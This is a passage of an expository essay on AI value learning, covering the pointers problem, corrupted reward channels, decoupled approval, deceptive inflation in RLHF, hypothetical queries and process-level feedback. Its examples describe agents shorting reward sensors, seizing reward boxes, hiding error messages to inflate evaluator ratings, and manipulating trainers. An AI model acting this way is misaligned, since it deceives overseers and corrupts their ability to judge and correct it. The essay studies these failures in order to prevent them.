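A learner that always preferred the intended concept would still need to have that concept. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that, for many human values, the learner isn't guaranteed to have it. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it and gives low rankings only to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI might conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

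People care about what happens in the world, whether or not they ever learn of it. This is the familiar difference between an environmental goal and a sensory one. Wentworth adds that people describe the world they care about in their own terms. He models a person as an agent with a causal network in its head, who chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that network. The utility depends mostly on latent variables, which the person infers rather than senses directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. An AI with a better model of physics might have no variable that corresponds to some of them.

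Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear how an AI should help. It could adopt the person's model of the world, but then it would make bad predictions. If it keeps its own model, what the person values may not be defined in it.

Many concepts do have counterparts. Trees recur all over the Earth, and examining one tells an observer something about the next, so even an alien would probably find the concept useful. The same is presumably true of bridges. Turner's story assumes it is also true of diamonds, relying on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The hypothesis is less reassuring for a goal such as treating people with dignity.

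This also weakens one advantage Demski claimed for model-utility learning. Retraining the classifier after the world model changes will always produce some boundary that fits the old examples as closely as possible, even if nothing in the new model corresponds to the old concept. A good fit on the old examples won't reveal the problem.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem either. They would have to predict the consequences of each action, and an action might not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth points out that a premodern thinker's model might have had no place for genetic engineering.

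One suggested solution is for the AI to learn the person's prior as well as their values. It could then work out what the person would believe and want if they had the AI's evidence. Demski thinks this isn't always enough. Suppose people base their whole morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. An AI might correctly predict how they would react to learning that there are no ghosts. But they might not trust that reaction, and might want to think carefully before anyone treated it as their true values.

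Demski uses depression as an example. Suppose people think of it as a single hidden condition, while an AI's more detailed model contains only a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is cured, and it would do worse if it replaced its better model with theirs. Demski proposes that it should use models that, in people's own judgment, track the things they care about. Most people would trust an outstanding psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone is, even if they didn't understand all of the psychiatrist's theory. They could come to trust an AI in the same way, by watching its results and examining its design for signs that it was trying to fool them.

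## The view that the feedback itself must change

A system that learns from people will almost inevitably model how their feedback arises. Under the labelling hypothesis, the system mistakes the process that produces the feedback for its goal. But designers can also use such a model by telling the system how the feedback goes wrong, so that it can account for the errors.

Suppose all ten mistakes in the earlier set of 1,000 labels fell among 20 recordings made at dusk, when the labellers could barely see. If the designers tell the learner to treat dusk labels as coin flips and the others as reliable, the intended concept needs one bit to encode each dusk label and none for the rest. That cuts the labelling hypothesis's advantage from 81 bits to 20. Some advantage remains because the labelling hypothesis still predicts every label, so a model of the errors may have to be combined with a different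 kind of feedback.

### Readings taken somewhere else

*Stable Pointers to Value II* ends by pointing to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In that paper's model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

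If the readings can be wrong in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. The robot might distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading might be the wrong one. For every possible world, another produces the same readings but has the opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth. They prove that every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

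Treating the reading as evidence about the goal, instead of maximizing it, doesn't solve this by itself. In one construction with at most two corrupt states, an agent that aims at true reward still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

The trouble is that an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from the corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of others. They make two assumptions about errors:

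- The designers may know of some safe states, where every reading is correct.
- At most q of the remaining states produce any wrong readings.

Suppose a bridge-building robot can be in its workshop, at a finished bridge, or in a room where a screen fills its camera with a video of a bridge. Only the finished bridge has a true reward of 1, and the others have 0. If each place gives a reading only about itself, the robot gets 0, 1 and 1. Even if it knows that at most one place is corrupt, it can't tell which one, if any. With decoupled feedback, it can collect nine readings:

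| Where the robot is | Reading for workshop | Reading for bridge | Reading for screen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Screen room | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A majority vote in each column correctly gives 0, 1 and 0. In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, it would need at least five observers. The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent can reach all of them, and that it always knows which state it is in.

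Careful human evaluations can meet the condition if people give them in the laboratory, where the designers have protected the sensors. Stories can meet it too, because people can tell a story about any situation from almost anywhere. Watching what people do is less reliable, since their actions mostly reveal the value of states they can soon reach.

The vote works because the errors depend on where the robot is. A person who mistakes plywood for steel will make the same mistake in the workshop and in the laboratory, so all the readings will agree on the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues suggest that other assumptions would suit human misjudgment better. They don't settle what happens when an agent can create new corruption, such as by building a delusion box around itself. They also rule out the labelling hypothesis by assuming that most readings give the true reward.

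*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combined this idea with approval-directed agents. At each step, the agent uses one policy to pick two actions independently. It carries out one, asks the user about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose the user rates building a bridge at 10 and seizing the reward box at 0, but a seized box adds 100 to every rating. An ordinary learner gets 10 for building and 100 for seizing, so it learns to seize the box. If the agent instead chooses which action to have rated independently of the action it takes, and seizes the box with probability p, the ratings average 10 + 100p for building and 100p for seizing, so building stays 10 points ahead whatever p is.

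In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper with the feedback, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The simulated ratings contained no information about tampering. But the guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, and an agent that could rewrite the box might make it favor particular actions. The theory also assumes that the user can judge each action's long-term effects.

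### What the evaluator believed

None of this helps if the evaluator never sees the part of the work that went wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In their model, the human sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares behaviours by the total reward they would have under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes the human saw everything, so it ends up rewarding behaviour for how good it looks.

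Suppose an assistant installs a graphics driver, worth +1, then fails to install a second package and produces an error worth −5, for a total of −4. If the assistant adds an instruction that hides error messages, the same failure leaves a clean log, and a trusting user scores the whole run at +1. RLHF then reinforces hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the best policy would, and people overestimate it more than they would that policy.

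A suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by printing long logs, even though the user dislikes them. This is overjustification, in which the system gets people to underestimate its work less but makes the work less valuable.

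Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur if each state always produces the same observation and RLHF's preferred policy differs in the relevant way from the best one. This follows because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and looks like 8, while the learned policy is worth 6 and looks like 9. The difference is −2 for the best policy and +3 for the learned one, so the learned policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

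Designers who know what the human saw and believed can do better, because they can apply each judgment to what the human thought had happened. Wentworth's imagined AI went wrong about unreported genocides because it treated a ranking of what someone thought was happening in each world as a ranking of what was really happening there.

Even a perfect model of the human's beliefs may not determine the goal. Let B be a matrix that turns the true value of every possible course of events into the value a human would expect after each set of observations. Two candidate goals produce identical feedback if B turns the difference between them into zero, or into the same constant everywhere. A constant is harmless because adding 5 to the value of every outcome doesn't change which is best. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the other differences that don't affect the feedback.

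In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. Suppose the user considers the two cases equally likely and values what they see at 5. The feedback then fits a value of 5 for success in both cases, but it also fits −90 for success with messages on and 100 for success with them off. A system that adopted the second pair of values would have a strong reason to switch the messages off. By contrast, in the example with long logs, the feedback determines the goal up to a constant.

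Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also proved that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. The experiments used a simulated human whose beliefs were known exactly, and that knowledge would be the hardest part to obtain in practice.

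Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole, rather than in probabilities over every possible sequence of events. In their model, a person's rating adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present.

Suppose an evaluator values validity at +2 and a security hole at −10, and gives +2 to a valid program without noticing its hole. If the evaluator never notices a hole in any program, the designers can't learn from the ratings how bad holes are, and a goal that rewards holes fits the ratings as well as one that penalizes them. But if the evaluator spots the hole in another valid program and rates it −8, the designers can infer that a hole is worth −10 and correct the first program's value to −8.

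So people have to recognize each kind of mistake at least sometimes, but not every time. More exactly, it is enough that the features of everything that could happen are combinations of the features people believed they saw. Lang and Forré show that the designers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features either. A larger model will do if it leaves no ambiguity and "covers" the evaluator's model, meaning that it can represent every goal and every pattern of feedback that the evaluator's model can.

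They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal features. A version of the model that imitates the human's limited understanding, perhaps through a prompt or an earlier stage of training, would represent what the human believed. The designers would fit values to the features in that version, then apply those values to the features in the more capable version. The proposal is untested, and its most speculative step is getting the imitating version to share the human's blind spots. It also requires the capable model to have features that correspond to human concepts, which Wentworth's example of ghosts puts in doubt.

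### Judging plans and invented cases

Belief models are meant to correct judgments about results. An approval-directed agent instead asks for a judgment before it carries out a plan that might deceive the judge. This still leaves the two difficulties Demski raises, which are whether the learned model of human judgment can be trusted and whether the agent can compete with agents that plan ahead.

Byrnes expands on both in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. A person can't inspect every plan, since a useful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations, and it would express its plans using a world model that people can't read. So the agent needs a learned stand-in for the person, which may be wrong or too ignorant to help. If an AI designing new nanotechnology considers a plan that depends on physics its supervisor has never heard of, an imitation of that supervisor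 can't evaluate the plan.

Christiano proposed a set of methods called Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) for building such agents. Byrnes doesn't think they would work well, but he wants to rescue the basic idea and uses human pride as an example. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and badly wants Hugh's approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but while considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it. That gives Alex a reason to drop the plan, though other motives may outweigh it.

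In this story, the imagined Hugh plays the role that the current human's rating plays in an approval-directed agent. This looks more practical, since people who act out of pride can also plan ahead. Hugh doesn't have to understand the work. Byrnes points out that a string theorist might behave well because of what Jesus or a cartoon character would think, though neither could assess string theory. This kind of approval can guide how someone behaves while leaving the technical questions to them.

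Imagined approval doesn't solve the problem of trust, because Alex responds to a belief about Hugh, and the real Hugh may not care about honesty. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes says he has no plan for building an AI this way, and his answer to whether the analogy leads to safe AI is "I don't know!"

Demski's human hypothesis evaluation asks people about invented cases as well as real ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried a version of this. Their system, ReQueST, first learns how its environment works from random exploration. It then makes up behaviours, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains several neural networks to predict the labels. It looks for behaviours that fall into four groups:

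- those on which the networks disagree most;
- those that they rate highest, in case the ratings are mistaken;
- those that they rate lowest, to learn about dangers without meeting them;
- those least like anything the user has already labelled.

They illustrate the benefit with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to cause any would agree in the usual cases, where the other track is empty or the current one has fewer people. Only an unusual case like the trolley problem reveals which rule the user follows.

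In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, who never misunderstand a question. A setting controls how realistic the invented behaviours must be. If it is too low, a real user may not understand the behaviours, and if it is too high, the system can't generate the revealing ones.

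ReQueST shows that invented cases can separate goals that ordinary examples can't. It doesn't test the labelling hypothesis, because its networks evaluated states of a game or a navigation task that didn't include the person doing the labelling. And looking for disagreement among the networks helps only if at least one has learned a different goal from the others.

### Feedback on reasoning

Two systems might give the same answers, even in hypothetical cases, but reach them in different ways. Suppose both propose the same sound design for a bridge, but one calculated the loads and the other predicted which drawing the client would approve. The drawings are the same, so no label on them can distinguish the two systems. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski argues that trainers need process-level feedback, which evaluates how a system reaches its answers, so that they can approve one kind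 of reasoning and reject the other.

The essay is about learning what is correct when no source of feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example is language. Children hear many mistakes and learn grammar rules that have exceptions, yet nearly all of them learn to recognize correct usage. A system that learned like this might discover that a trainer's labels get worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". It would learn its own model of the errors, whereas the learner in the dusk example was given one by its designers.

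The designers then need a standard for judging whether the system has learned the right model. They could have the system learn that standard too, but then they would need a standard for judging that learning, and so on. Demski wants a single learner that handles all these levels together and accepts feedback on every part of itself. If nobody could correct the part that corrects the others, its faults would remain.

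If a learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses, a trainer can give it a crude form of process-level feedback by setting a bad hypothesis's probability to zero. Demski objects that this doesn't generalize. Suppose the intended concept has a probability of 40%, and four similar bad hypotheses have 15% each. If the trainer rules out one of the four, the learner has to rescale the rest to add up to 100%. The intended concept rises to 47%, but each remaining bad hypothesis also rises, to about 18%, even though the trainer has just rejected a similar one.

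The trainer would have to find and remove every bad hypothesis separately. The same problem arises with examples, where the trainer would have to list every trick with a television or a projector. Demski would like rejecting one hypothesis to count against similar ones, so the learner has to form a general idea of what makes a hypothesis bad. But the part of the learner that makes those judgments also has to be open to correction.

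Demski's first attempt is a recursive quantilizer. An ordinary quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of options that its designers consider safe, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the recursive version, the scoring function, the safe set and the percentage all come from the same process, so feedback can change any of them. Demski presents it as a proof of concept, to show that the requirements aren't impossible to meet.

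In 2024 Demski set out a stronger requirement, complete feedback, under which trainers can make any change they want to the system. Demski argues that anything less leaves some bad hypotheses that no feedback can remove. One example is wireheading. Another is a hypothesis that predicts well for its own purposes, which training a system to predict well can't rule out.

Demski describes the idea using logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities in which simulated traders bet on whether statements are true. Trainers could add any trader, including one that cancelled every bet by a trader they distrusted. The system would accept all the feedback it had already received, but it wouldn't have to trust feedback it expected to receive later. Trainers would teach it to distrust any approval it could get only by manipulating them. Demski calls complete feedback necessary for safety but far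 from sufficient, because the trainers still have to notice manipulative hypotheses and reject them.

Byrnes objected that logical induction deals with beliefs, while accepting correction is about desires, and that in people these are separate systems. Someone can find a plan attractive but think it unlikely to work, or the reverse. Demski replied that the distinction matters less than it seems, because predictions affect the world when people act on them. A learner that solves mazes by predicting the value of each move still behaves like an agent.

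Byrnes also objects that if a trainer makes a change that increases the errors that training reduces, further training may counteract the change. If a trainer removed the labelling hypothesis, more training on the same kind of labels would tend to bring back something similar, because it fits those labels better. Process-level feedback would therefore have to change what training rewards, as well as remove what training has already produced.

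Byrnes also doubted that an AI needs such a rich set of hypotheses. Its predictive part could be a limited model, with the agency coming from the rest of the system. He asked whether observation-utility agents already solve wireheading in principle. They solve the easy problem, but someone still has to teach them what to score.

Process-level feedback can work only if people understand enough of a system's hypotheses to judge them. Demski thinks this is unrealistic without powerful tools for seeing inside the system. Even with such tools, the system would have to generalize from the simple hypotheses people can follow to the difficult ones they can't. It might interpret their feedback in a harmful way, so it would need to start out well-disposed. The system would also have to run a hypothesis to evaluate it, which could be dangerous even if it assigned that hypothesis a very low probability.

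Lang and Forré point to one existing tool, the sparse autoencoder, which translates a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Turner's plan to check what a diamond activates in a network would need something similar. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding an AI for explanations that a simulated human could understand and check, though the designers would then have to trust the simulation.

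The labelling hypothesis might be one of the easier cases. If a tool showed that a system's idea of a bridge depended on whether someone had labelled the recording, a trainer would know at once that something was wrong. A hypothesis built from concepts that no human has would be much harder to judge. People might trust a system with such a hypothesis as they trust Demski's outstanding psychiatrist, but that trust usually comes from watching results, and a system that is good at producing convincing results would earn it too.
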